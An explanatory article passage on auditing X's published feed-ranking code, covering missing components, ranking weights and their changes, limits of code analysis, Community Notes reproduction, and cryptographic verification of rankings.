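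| Settings and data behind the reputation score | Unclear |
| The system that produces Grok's labels | Code published, Grok's instructions missing |
| Definitions of Grok's labels, including political inclination | Unclear, and incomplete without the instructions |
| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | Unclear |
| Table of evergreen posts | Unclear |
| Index of evergreen videos | Unclear |
| Source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | Unclear |
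| Video product behind the carousel | Unclear |

The release provides the ranking weights, one of the most important pieces of information that readers lacked in 2025. They can now tell which types of engagement X rewards.

Without Phoenix's live parameters, the effect of a checkmark, if the model still takes it into account, is as uncertain as before. Leibniz-HBI doubted that partial publication would bring clarity, and that doubt still applies to this question.

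The published code only partly explains Grok's labels. According to X's documentation, Grox, the classifying service whose code X published in May, also detects spam and breaches of the platform's rules. Antipov notes that under the rules published in August, some labels, including one for suspected spam, hide a post from everyone except the author's followers. This could explain why an author suddenly stops reaching new readers. But *What's missing* reports that X left out Grok's instructions and some of the rule files, and replaced several severity thresholds with the number 9.99. If severity runs from 0 to 1, as a probability would, those rules would never take effect for anyone who ran the published code unaltered.

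Some of the unclear entries may no longer matter. X says it has removed all hand-engineered features from the new system, so the reputation score may be gone, and the evergreen table with it. Someone would have to repeat the backward trace on the new repository to find out.

### Two billion lines of code

X's release is small by industry standards. The size of a codebase became an argument in the litigation over the American law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose access to the US market. In 2022 TikTok had offered the government an agreement that would let Oracle, an American software company, inspect its source code, including the recommendation engine, but the government rejected it.

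The often-reported claims that TikTok has two billion lines of code and that reviewing them would take years both come from a declaration by a government official, Newman, in the record before the U.S. Supreme Court (2024). ByteDance gave the government the two billion figure in 2022. For comparison, Newman gave about 50 million lines for the Windows operating system and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review TikTok's code even if the code did not change, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

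TikTok's expert, Simkins, who had designed code reviews for the government, did not dispute the total but called the comparison misleading. The 2 billion lines included everything that ran on TikTok's servers as well as the app, while the Windows and Zoom figures were for software on a user's own machine. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, which is still about 30 times the size of the X release that Bekavac and Mayer audited.

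Simkins also pointed out that the agreement gave Oracle only 180 days for its first review. Reviewing two billion lines in three years would mean covering about 1.8 million lines a day, and doing it in 180 days would mean about 11 million a day. Oracle would have run automated scans, compared borrowed open-source code with the public originals, and had people read only selected parts, using an inventory from ByteDance as a guide. After the first review, it would have had to examine only the changes. It would also have run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved.

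The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that upheld the law, treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgement and deferred to the government because national security was at stake, without deciding who was right. The court record therefore shows that the government gave these figures and where it got them, but not that a useful review would take three years.

Newman also raised an objection that would apply to a program of any length. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, which the company calls "heating", and viewers cannot tell when this has happened. A reviewer who had verified every line of code would know that the feature existed, but not which videos the staff had promoted or why. Simkins replied that each promotion would carry an identification number and need approval from a separate American subsidiary, and that Oracle and an outside monitor would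 compare the records with TikTok's written policy. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on records and approvals, and neither side proposed to detect the misuse of heating by reading code.

### What no analysis can decide in general

Reviewers also face a mathematical limit, however much code a company publishes and however long they have to read it. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

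The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If someone had a perfect checker for whether a ranking program ever demotes a particular newspaper's posts, they could use it to decide whether any program P finishes. They would write a ranking program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, demotes the newspaper's posts. This program demotes the posts only if P finishes, so checking it for demotion would also settle whether P finishes. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

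The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not to its text, so anyone can still search the code for the newspaper's name. Whether a given line ever runs is a question about behaviour, and no general method can answer it for every program. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this difficulty by asking the easier question of whether the registered pipeline connects to the component.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and an auditor has just one program to examine. Engineers can prove particular properties of particular programs, and they use automatic tools that sometimes reach no answer or raise a false alarm. According to X's documentation, Phoenix scores each post in a batch using information about the viewer but not about the other posts, so a post's score should not depend on what else is in the batch. A reader can check this by looking for the code that enforces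 it, and by running the small model that X published on the same post in different batches and comparing the scores. Because this property comes from the model's structure and not from what it has learned, the small model is a fair place to test it.

Other properties seem obvious but fail for some inputs. Multiplying a score by 0.75 moves a post down the ranking if the score is positive, but up if it is negative, because −1 becomes −0.75. X's formula includes negative ranking weights, so an auditor would want to know how the code treats scores below zero. Checking this takes a few lines of reading and a handful of test cases. Tests can reveal a fault but can't prove that none exists, unless they cover every possible input.

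### Volume or missing parts

AI models have made it much easier to work through large amounts of code. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude to find definitions and trace references between files, which is slow and tedious work for a person. They then checked every claim against the code themselves. This matters because a model asked for surprising findings could easily present the competitor filters from 2023 as still in use.

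AI models can help an auditor read published code faster, but they cannot recover what was left out. *cross-LLM analysis* (2026), a web page that compares how GPT-5, Gemini and Grok 4 read X's May release, lists the live parameters of Phoenix, the production indexes and the raw engagement data among the missing parts. People who read the code found much the same parts missing.

For X, then, the missing parts are now the main obstacle. All 13 dead ends in the 2025 code exist because X left something out, so more time would not have resolved any of them. The backward method also keeps the work manageable, because the effort depends more on how many decisions the auditor wants to trace than on how many lines the repository contains.

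The volume of code still matters to anyone who needs to show that something is absent. An auditor can prove that a mechanism exists by finding it once, but proving that no hidden mechanism exists would mean ruling it out everywhere, and Bekavac and Mayer say that complete coverage of even X's code is unrealistic. The American government faced this problem with TikTok, because it feared that the company might be hiding something. AI models should help, because they can go through files that no person would open. But a company could hide a preference outside the code, in a configuration value, the training data or a tool like heating.

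The missing parts would also take different skills to audit. An auditor who obtained the configuration values and Grok's instructions could read them. The live parameters of Phoenix are numbers that a reader can't interpret, so the auditor would have to run the model. Bekavac and Mayer suggest giving it posts that differ only in whether the author has a checkmark and comparing the scores.

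## Why the same code can rank differently

X's published code specifies the formula that turns predicted actions into a score. The predictions come from a trained model, and staff can change the ranking weights and switches without rewriting the code. Two copies of the same code can therefore produce quite different feeds.

### How a model learns to predict a reply

A ranking model learns from examples. Each one records what the system knew about a viewer and a post, and what the viewer did on seeing the post. Training starts with arbitrary parameters, so the first predictions are useless. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 2% chance of replying to a post, and in the example the viewer did reply. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected that prediction, then adjusts them all slightly to raise it. If the viewer did not reply, the program adjusts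 them to lower it. If training goes well, viewers will reply in about two of every hundred cases where the trained model predicts a 2% chance of a reply.

The model learns from records of replies, which don't include people's reasons for replying. It therefore learns to find posts that get replies, including ones people can't stand. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Stanford survey of 715 users, traces the clash between people's feeds and their values to learning from this kind of evidence, which records what people do but not why.

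Engineers chose each input to Twitter's 2023 ranking model and wrote code to calculate it. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the model had several thousand of these inputs, covering the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement. Phoenix, X's 2026 model, is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of items and learns which of them matter for each prediction. According to X's documentation, it learns what is relevant from the sequence of a viewer's past actions, without inputs designed by engineers.

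Suppose X's feed began to favour screenshots of articles over links to them. In a system of hand-written rules, some line of code would probably mention screenshots or links. In Phoenix, the preference could be spread across millions of parameters, and no file would contain either word. The 2023 model was also a neural network, so the difference is one of degree. Readers of the code can still see how much weight X gives a reply, but they have even less chance than before of seeing which posts the model predicts will get replies.

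### Narayanan's case for data over code

In 2023 Narayanan argued that a model's training data shapes its behaviour more than its learning method does, because the patterns of behaviour are in the data and the method only extracts them. Anyone who wants to know how the system affects the spread of information needs its configuration, its trained models and an understanding of how users and the algorithm influence each other.

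An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the data a model learned from. It uses three of X's ranking weights from August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested". Post A is a holiday photo and post B is a complaint about a referee. One model learned from records made during a football tournament, and another learned from records made in the quieter months that followed. Their predictions are the same for the photo but differ for the complaint.

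| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both models | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0568 |
| B, tournament model | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.0836 |
| B, later model | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.003 | −0.0096 |

With the tournament model, B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.0836 and ranks above A. With the later model, B's score falls below zero and A ranks first, although the code and ranking weights are unchanged. Nearly half of the fall comes from a difference of 0.001 between the models' predictions of how likely the viewer is to press "not interested". When rare actions have large ranking weights, small errors in the model can change the order.

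X's August code would raise B's score from −0.0096 to just above zero. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the system squeezes negative totals into a narrow band there, below every other post, and keeps their order. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it, but the system makes this adjustment before it discounts posts from strangers, so the discount can only lower their scores.

### Weights and switches that move

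The ranking weights in the example were soon out of date. One user who reads every release has logged the values for "not interested" in the public repository.

| Time in 2026 | Ranking weight | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | – |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% |

The first two increases are exactly 10%, so they look more like round numbers someone chose than the results of a new calculation.

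Relative to a like, the penalty for "not interested" shrank between August and December, from 86.4 likes to 78.7. Its own weight seems to have grown steadily, but the like weight rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. The ratio matters more than either weight itself, because multiplying every ranking weight by the same amount would leave the order of posts unchanged. Following a single weight through the releases can therefore easily mislead readers about the direction of a change.

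If the reply weight was still 5 in December, post A would score 0.0651 with the new values, and post B would score 0.0669 with the tournament model. B's lead would have shrunk from 0.0268 to 0.0018 with no change to the code or the model.

Switches can have larger effects than weights. X's November label for posts that fish for replies is meant to cancel the credit for expected replies. Whether it does depends on the last switch, inside the ranking step, which the user who kept the log could not find. If B carried the label and the switch was on, B would lose 0.15 under the August weights and drop to the bottom of the feed. If the switch was off, the label would have no effect.

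The user guessed that it was on, because X probably wouldn't look up the labels of the top 200 candidates for every feed and then ignore them. That is plausible but not certain, since engineers sometimes test whether a new component can handle the load by running it without using its results.

The repository contains several other features that X could turn on without publishing anything new:

- The December code includes a 70% cut for posts by strangers that draw more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual.
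- An alternative way of scoring compares each post with the average of its batch.
- New users could get a feed made up almost entirely of accounts they follow, because an optional rule multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001.
- X can withhold a fixed percentage of posts from each viewer as an experiment. The code assigns every pair of post and viewer a number from 0 to 99, so the same person always misses the same posts.

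All four were off, or set to zero, in the published defaults. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting small accounts already depend on which experimental group a user belongs to. Those settings may have no single live value to publish.

### The loop between ranking and users

People can only react to posts they see, so the feed affects the data the model learns from. A viewer's recent actions become part of the input to the next request, so a few likes can change the feed within minutes. The model's parameters change more slowly, when X retrains it on newer records.

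Suppose a viewer would like 15% of posts about cycling and 15% of posts about chess, but happens to like four of the first twenty cycling posts and two of the first twenty chess posts. The model estimates 20% for cycling and 10% for chess, so the system starts to show mostly cycling. With more cycling posts, that estimate drifts down towards the true 15%. The chess estimate stays near 10% because the viewer rarely sees a chess post that could correct it. Someone who obtained the model could not tell whether the low prediction for chess came from the viewer's taste or from chance in the first twenty posts. X's code partly guards against this by occasionally moving a little-seen post up the feed, but it does this to test the post, not the model's estimates of each viewer's taste.

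The loop also affects conversations. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that data about mutual followers had been "missing from the algo", so people saw fewer of their friends in their replies. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), Bier thought this made replies feel like a battleground full of strangers. In *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Moon (2026) described the fix as a boost for replies. The change documented in the August code is less direct. It adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutual followers, so how much it helps a friend's post depends on the predicted probability that the viewer will reply. But friends who see more of each other's posts can reply to more of them, and those replies become examples for the next round of training.

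For this reason, Narayanan held that understanding the loop would take extensive research and experiments. Calculating one viewer's feed from the code would already be hard, and the loop makes that feed depend on what everyone else did the day before.

### Labels that a second run may not reproduce

A language model such as Grok can also label the same post differently from one run to the next. Given a post and instructions to label it, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word. Many systems then pick a word at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives a borderline post a 60% chance of the label "spam", two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An operator can set the system to always pick the most likely word, which removes most of this variation, but small differences in how computers round their calculations can still change the label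 in a close case. Updating the model or rewording the instructions can change many labels at once.

Phoenix has less of this problem because the system uses its probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer from them. With the same parameters and inputs, Phoenix should give nearly the same score each time.

This is why Bekavac and Mayer say that auditors will need Grok's stored labels as well as its instructions. The labels matter most for finding out why a particular post disappeared, while the instructions are more useful for judging whether X's idea of spam is reasonable.

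### Rebuilding the ranker from public data

Outsiders can still run the small Phoenix model from X's May release, which has only two transformer layers and represents each item with 256 numbers. With the August release, they can also train a reduced version on synthetic data. Training it is a good way to learn how the system works, but the model can learn only the patterns that whoever generated the data chose to include. Narayanan thought the same exercise, which Twitter suggested in 2023, would be valuable for engineers but of limited use to people studying how information spreads.

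Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking model and trained it on real posts about the 2024 American election to find out whether X's formula favours posts that link to unreliable sources. They suspected that it does because it adds up scores for different kinds of engagement. Under the 2023 weights, 27 likes counted as much as one reply, so likes could make up for missing replies even if a post was unlikely to cause discussion. Li and Gao regard likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to mainstream news.

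Classifying every reply as thoughtful is questionable because many people reply in anger. Li and Gao tried three other ways of dividing the actions, and the results were in the same direction.

The study used 40.3 million posts from May to November 2024, when the 2023 algorithm was in use. About 2.2% linked to a site on its list of unreliable sites or its list of mainstream news outlets. Its model predicted four actions from 18 inputs. The ranking weights for replies, reposts and likes came from Twitter's published file. The file did not list a weight for quotes, so the study used 2. The simulator gave each post views in proportion to its score, with about 101 for the median post, and then drew the number of reactions at random.

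Li and Gao compared the simulator with 18,884 real posts. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the actual impressions. The simulator's average number of replies was also close to the real average, but Li and Gao had tuned it to match the real reply counts. It was less accurate in reproducing how unevenly exposure is distributed on X. The top tenth of posts received 82.5% of exposure in the simulator, compared with 98.1% on X.

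Each version of the formula was then run 100 times, using 2,500 low-credibility posts and 2,500 mainstream posts. The strongest alternative was a gate, which multiplies a post's score by a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the model predicts few replies and quotes. The figures show how much the average exposure of low-credibility posts changed relative to that of mainstream posts.

| Change to the formula | Change in relative exposure |
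|---|---|
| Reduce the score of posts likely to get few replies and quotes (the gate) | −37.8 |
| Let likes and reposts count only in proportion to replies and quotes | −16.1 |
| Penalise a high ratio of quick to thoughtful reactions | −2.6 |
| Keep the formula and halve the reply weight | +1.5 |

Changing the weights alone did little to limit low-credibility posts. Of the 2,083 combinations that Li and Gao tried, 74.3% helped such posts, and only 1% had even half of the gate's effect. The best combination put all the weight on quotes, which no platform is likely to do.

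They also tested the new values from August 2026, lowering the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 and raising the quote weight to 5. The relative exposure of low-credibility posts changed by +0.8, with a standard error of 0.71, so there may have been no real change. The order of posts stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean the same order. Judging by this test, the much-discussed cut in the value of replies had very little effect. But the test covered only four of the roughly sixty predictions in the August formula. It left out the penalties for reports and "not interested", the weight of 20 for copying a link and the bonus for mutual followers.

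### What the reconstruction cannot show

Li and Gao show that their version of X's formula gives unreliable posts more exposure than a stricter formula would. This is useful to know, but it is a smaller claim than the paper's title suggests, which is that these posts reached more people than mainstream news. On average, they drew about a third as many impressions as mainstream news in reality, and slightly more than a third in the simulation. The gate pushes them further behind.

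The gate doesn't detect falsehood either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate did not demote the misleading ones any more than the rest. They repeated the check with 851 posts that carried Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X's users. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without a note, so the gate would have demoted them slightly less.

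The simulator also leaves out central features of X's feed. All 18 inputs describe the author, the post or the time of day, so every viewer gets the same ranking, whereas X's model is meant to distinguish between viewers. Although the study is about how fast posts spread, exposure in the simulator depends only on the score, and a repost brings no new viewers. That is why the results were identical with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 simulated users. Li and Gao also kept the model fixed, so they measured the immediate effect of a new formula, but not what would happen once users had reacted and the model had learned from them.

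Other simulators do include that loop. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) describes one in which recommendations change who is connected to whom, and the connections then change the recommendations. Researchers can start two copies from identical conditions, turn recommendations on in only one, and compare the results. They cannot do this with real platforms, where news events and new features also affect what happens. But someone has to program how the simulated users behave, and each feature of real life added to the simulation is another assumption to defend.

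Li and Gao propose that a platform test the gate on live users. X could easily do so, because the gate uses only predictions the system already makes.

### Does the evidence support Narayanan?

Some of Li and Gao's checks bear on Narayanan's argument, though they did not set out to test it. They trained three types of model on the same data: the type Twitter used in 2023, a simpler neural network and a transformer. All three gave the same pattern, and the effect on scores was only about a fifth larger with the transformer than with the 2023 type. Removing all information about a post's author made more difference, shrinking the effect by 60%. So for this question, at least, the model's inputs mattered more than its design.

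Li and Gao also trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The effect on exposure ranged from −15.5 to −21.3, a difference of more than a third. Even someone who trained a model with all of X's code and data might get one noticeably different from the model X uses.

The other half of Narayanan's claim, that different data would produce very different behaviour, remains largely untested here. Li and Gao repeated their analysis on a neighbouring week and got almost the same result, −16.3 against −16.1, but two adjacent weeks of one election provide similar data. A proper test would use the same code to train one model on records from, say, Brazil and another on records from Japan, then have both rank the same posts. It would compare their disagreement with that between two types of model trained on one country's records. It should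 also compare the order of individual posts, because two models can agree on an average over thousands of posts and still disagree about any one of them. X has the records needed for this test, which outsiders mostly lack.

### The privacy objection and its limits

Narayanan wanted more transparency but accepted that Twitter could not release its models or training data without violating users' privacy. The training data records what people read, liked and reported. Removing names would not be enough, because many replies and reposts are public, and anyone could match them to the records to identify users and see their private actions.

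A trained model can also contain personal information, though this is less obvious. Phoenix stores numbers that represent individual users and looks them up by account identifier. Someone with the full model could enter a politician's identifier along with posts about an illness or a political movement, and see which posts the model predicted the politician would like. The predictions might be wrong, and would be less accurate without the politician's recent history, but they could still embarrass or expose someone.

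Researchers often publish synthetic data instead of real data. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) uses X posts linked to the identities of survey respondents. The researchers' ethics approval did not allow them to share those links, so they published their code with an invented dataset in the same format. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on advertising systems, came with a public simulator in Facebook's research repository, but without the production data or trained models. Outsiders can use such releases to check that a method works as described, but not to check what it found about real people.

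A company can separate the personal parts of a model from the rest. X, for example, could publish the parameters that all users share and leave out the table of individual users. It would first have to test whether the shared parameters had memorised anything about particular people, and the incomplete model would predict less accurately. By releasing the small model from May, X has at least shown that it is willing to publish some trained parameters.

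X could also let outsiders query the live model without giving them a copy. An auditor could submit pairs of test posts for a viewer with a made-up history and receive the predictions, so no real user's data would need to leave the company. X would have to limit the number of queries, because spammers would also want to use the service and a rival could use enough answers to train an imitation.

Some of what X leaves out contains no information about individual users. According to *What's missing*, the August release does not explain which actions the system includes in a viewer's action history, or in what form. An outsider who had all of Phoenix's parameters would still need this information to give the model the right input. X could also say which months and countries its training data covers, how many examples of each action the data contains and how often the company retrains the model.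 These details would not let anyone reproduce the feed, but they would help researchers judge where the model is likely to be biased, without revealing what any user had liked.

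## Checking that the published code is the code in use

X's published code explains how X ranks people's feeds only if X runs that code, and the repository cannot show that it does. The repository is a collection of text files on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. X's servers run programs that engineers built from their own copy of the files. If an engineer added a line to that copy before building the program, the public files would not change. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs.

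The published code and the code in use can also differ without any intent to deceive, for instance when engineers fix a fault overnight and publish the change weeks later. Bekavac and Mayer therefore ask platforms to number their releases to match the versions of the live system, so that auditors can say which period a finding applies to. They audited one fixed commit so that X could not alter the code they read, but the commit does not show what code X was running that day.

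There are several ways to check that the published code is the code in use. Outsiders can run the published code on public data and compare the results with the platform's, the company can supply mathematical proofs, special chips can report which software a server has loaded, and inspectors can examine the systems on site. X already lets outsiders compare results for one of its smaller systems, and Musk has promised inspections for the whole platform.

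### Running the program again: Community Notes

Community Notes is X's system for letting users correct each other. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses these ratings to determine which notes everyone sees. X publishes both the algorithm's code and the ratings.

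The algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out its core, and four of them work on Community Notes at X. The program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

- m is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
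- i_u is the user's generosity, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's own score, and it decides whether X displays the note.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the program who is on the left or the right. It works out the scale from the ratings, by placing people who tend to agree near each other. To do so it looks for the values that make the following sum, taken over all ratings, as small as possible:

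(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + m²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The program minimises a sum of penalties, the first for wrong predictions and the rest for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on the group of values containing a note's own score is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and raises a note's own score only for approval that viewpoint does not explain.

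In this invented example, m is 0.3, every user has average generosity (i_u = 0), and users stand at either −1 or +1 on the viewpoint scale. With those values fixed, minimising the sum gives these results for three notes:

| Ratings the note received | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from equal numbers on both sides | 0 | 0.61 |
| "Helpful" from the +1 side, "not helpful" from as many on the −1 side | 0.49 | 0.17 |
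| "Helpful" from the +1 side, no ratings from the other | 0.57 | 0.11 |

X displays a note if its score is above 0.40, so only the first note appears. The third note has only positive ratings but the lowest score. Its ratings are 0.7 above the general level, and the program can attribute that difference to the note's quality or to its viewpoint. The penalty for using viewpoint is one-fifth as large, so the program attributes five times as much of the difference to viewpoint as to quality. A thousand more ratings from the same side would not change the score.

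The usual threshold was still 0.40 in 2026, according to Selvam and colleagues, but X has added other steps around the formula. The system now looks for groups of contributors who rate together, tries to predict whether a note's status will flip, and holds back some promising notes while it gathers more ratings. Reproducing X's decisions therefore requires the whole program, not just the formula.

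### What researchers found when they ran it

X's *Open-source code* gives instructions for the check. Readers download the data, put the files next to the code and run one command. This produces a file with a score and a status for every note, which X says will match the live system at the time of the data. For an exact match, the first half of the program needs data one hour older than the second half, because X runs the halves separately, though X says the hour makes very little difference.

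Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, ran the published code on data from May 2025, with almost 1.8 million notes and 150 million ratings. Of the statuses they reproduced, 99.7% matched X's. A high match rate is somewhat easier to reach because most notes never collect enough agreement for a decision. In the January 2025 data, 88% had the status "needs more ratings", so a program that gave every note that status would have been right 88% of the time. The 99.7% rate is still well above that. If it held for all 1.8 million notes, about 5,400 would have a different status, and anyone with the data could look into them one by one.

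The computing required is modest for a university but substantial for a private person. Selvam and colleagues used a single machine with 40 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. Their experiments went well beyond one run and took at most 100 hours in total.

Running the program also lets researchers study its effects, which matter more to most people than whether the published code matches the code in use. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their status and disappeared. Many ratings came in once a note was visible. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Notes on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to disappear.

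*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the published program to study a September 2022 rule that made the right to write notes depend on how often a contributor's ratings agreed with the final result. The study ran the program on the data as it stood each week and compared contributors' viewpoints before and after 1 October. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The paper concludes that people adapted their ratings to keep the right to write notes. That is plausible, but Musk bought Twitter about four weeks after 1 October, and many things about the site and its users changed that winter. People who had lived through the rule change shifted more than newcomers did, which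 supports the paper's conclusion but doesn't rule out other causes.

Nobody could have done either study from the code alone, or from the displayed notes alone.

### Where the check fails, and why it does not work for feeds

A successful run shows that the published program, given the published ratings, produces the decisions X made. The check would miss a different program that X secretly used if it always gave the same answers, but that would hardly matter. The ratings are a more serious weakness, because they come from X. If the company deleted some ratings before scoring the notes and publishing the data, the results would still match. Contributors have a partial defence, because the data record the note, the time and the rating. Those who know what they rated could look for their own entries, and enough missing ones would expose the deletion.

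The check also comes late, because X publishes the ratings after 48 hours. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that a note cuts a post's reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it appears after about 48. By the time an outsider could show that X had wrongly withheld a note, most of the damage would be done. The threat of later discovery may still keep a company honest, much as an annual audit does.

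The home feed lacks nearly everything that makes this check possible. A note has one status that everyone can see, whereas every viewer gets a different feed. To reproduce a single refresh, a researcher would need the viewer's recent actions, the candidates, the stored labels from Grok, the model parameters and the configuration values for the viewer's experimental group, all from the same moment. Most of this is private or unpublished. The 2025 code also contained an option to add random noise to the ranking weights, and if it was turned on, the researcher would need the random numbers too. X could give each user a record of their own requests, but researchers would still lack the model.

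### Sealed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography makes it possible to check a calculation without seeing what went into it. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues brought this idea to lawyers and policymakers in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision to account. In their view, people are first owed "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision-maker should fix the rules in advance and apply the same rules to everyone.

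Their scheme begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A company runs its model parameters and ranking weights, together with a secret random number, through a function that returns a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the contents from the string, and the company cannot change them later without producing a different string. If a court ordered X to reveal the contents, anyone could check that they matched the published string.

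The second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In machine learning, a company that wants to keep its model private usually makes the proof and a user checks it, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024). For a feed, the statement might be "this post's score of 0.45 is what the committed model and ranking weights produce for this viewer".

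Many modern proofs work roughly like this. The company breaks the calculation down into additions and multiplications and encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two particular polynomials are identical if every step is correct and differ otherwise. The checker compares them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than *d* points, so with a degree of 100 million and 2²⁵⁰ possible points, a false calculation would pass with a negligible probability, below 1 in 2²²³. Further cryptography lets the checker make the comparison without seeing the polynomials.

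Kroll and colleagues also considered systems that use randomness, such as the American lottery for immigration visas, where an applicant cannot tell an honest draw from a rigged one. The organiser can commit to a secret random number before the draw and combine it with a public random number that nobody controls, so that nobody can steer the result. A platform could use the same method to generate the noise in its rankings or to assign users to experiments.

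### What proofs cost

In April 2023, shortly after Twitter published its code, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using such proofs to check Twitter's rankings while keeping the model secret. *ZKML* (2024), by Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang, describes a system that could make proofs for several realistic models, including the one behind Twitter's recommendations, which had about 48 million parameters. The model makes a prediction almost instantly, but making a proof of it took minutes, and checking that proof takes well under a second.

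At five minutes per proof, the 1,500 or so candidates for one refresh of one person's feed would need about 125 hours of computing, so proving everything isn't feasible.

Researchers have since produced proofs for larger models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents a compiler that turns models into proofs automatically and combines many small proofs in parallel. Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. The Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes for a single training step on a model with 10 million parameters, and training takes many steps. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists work on proofs for fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an already trained model.

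A platform could deter cheating by proving only a random sample of its rankings. Suppose X committed to its model and to the inputs and scores of every request, and an auditor then chose requests at random and demanded proofs. If X had cheated in 1% of requests, an auditor who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Random samples would almost certainly miss cheating aimed at a single journalist, so people who suspected it would need the right to demand proofs for their own posts.

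Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues extended the idea in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their protocol, a company commits to its training data and model parameters and proves that the parameters came from training on that data. An auditor can then ask any question a program can answer, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. They showed that this works for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, including audits for censorship and copyrighted material. With this protocol, an auditor could make the checkmark comparison that Bekavac and Mayer suggest without X having to hand over Phoenix.

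A proof covers the calculation but not the accuracy of its inputs. If Grok has wrongly labelled a post as spam, X could still prove that it applied the label correctly. A proof about the ranking model also doesn't cover posts the system never retrieved. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but models normally use decimals, so engineers have to convert the model first. The converted model behaves almost identically, but an auditor would want to know that the platform uses the converted model, or at least how often its results differ from the original's.

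X has published no commitments or proofs of this kind for its feed, as far as the accounts of its releases show. A commitment alone would take almost no effort, since X would only have to publish one string each time it updated Phoenix. If a dispute later reached a court or regulator, the string would settle which model had been in use, provided something tied it to the servers.

### Reproducible builds and chips that report their software

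Before a server can run source code, a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions, and the result is called a build. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time, the folder or the order in which it read the inputs. If engineers remove these differences and publish the exact versions of all their tools, anyone can compile the source and get an identical file. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use of the web, has done this for years so that users can check that nobody has tampered with the download.

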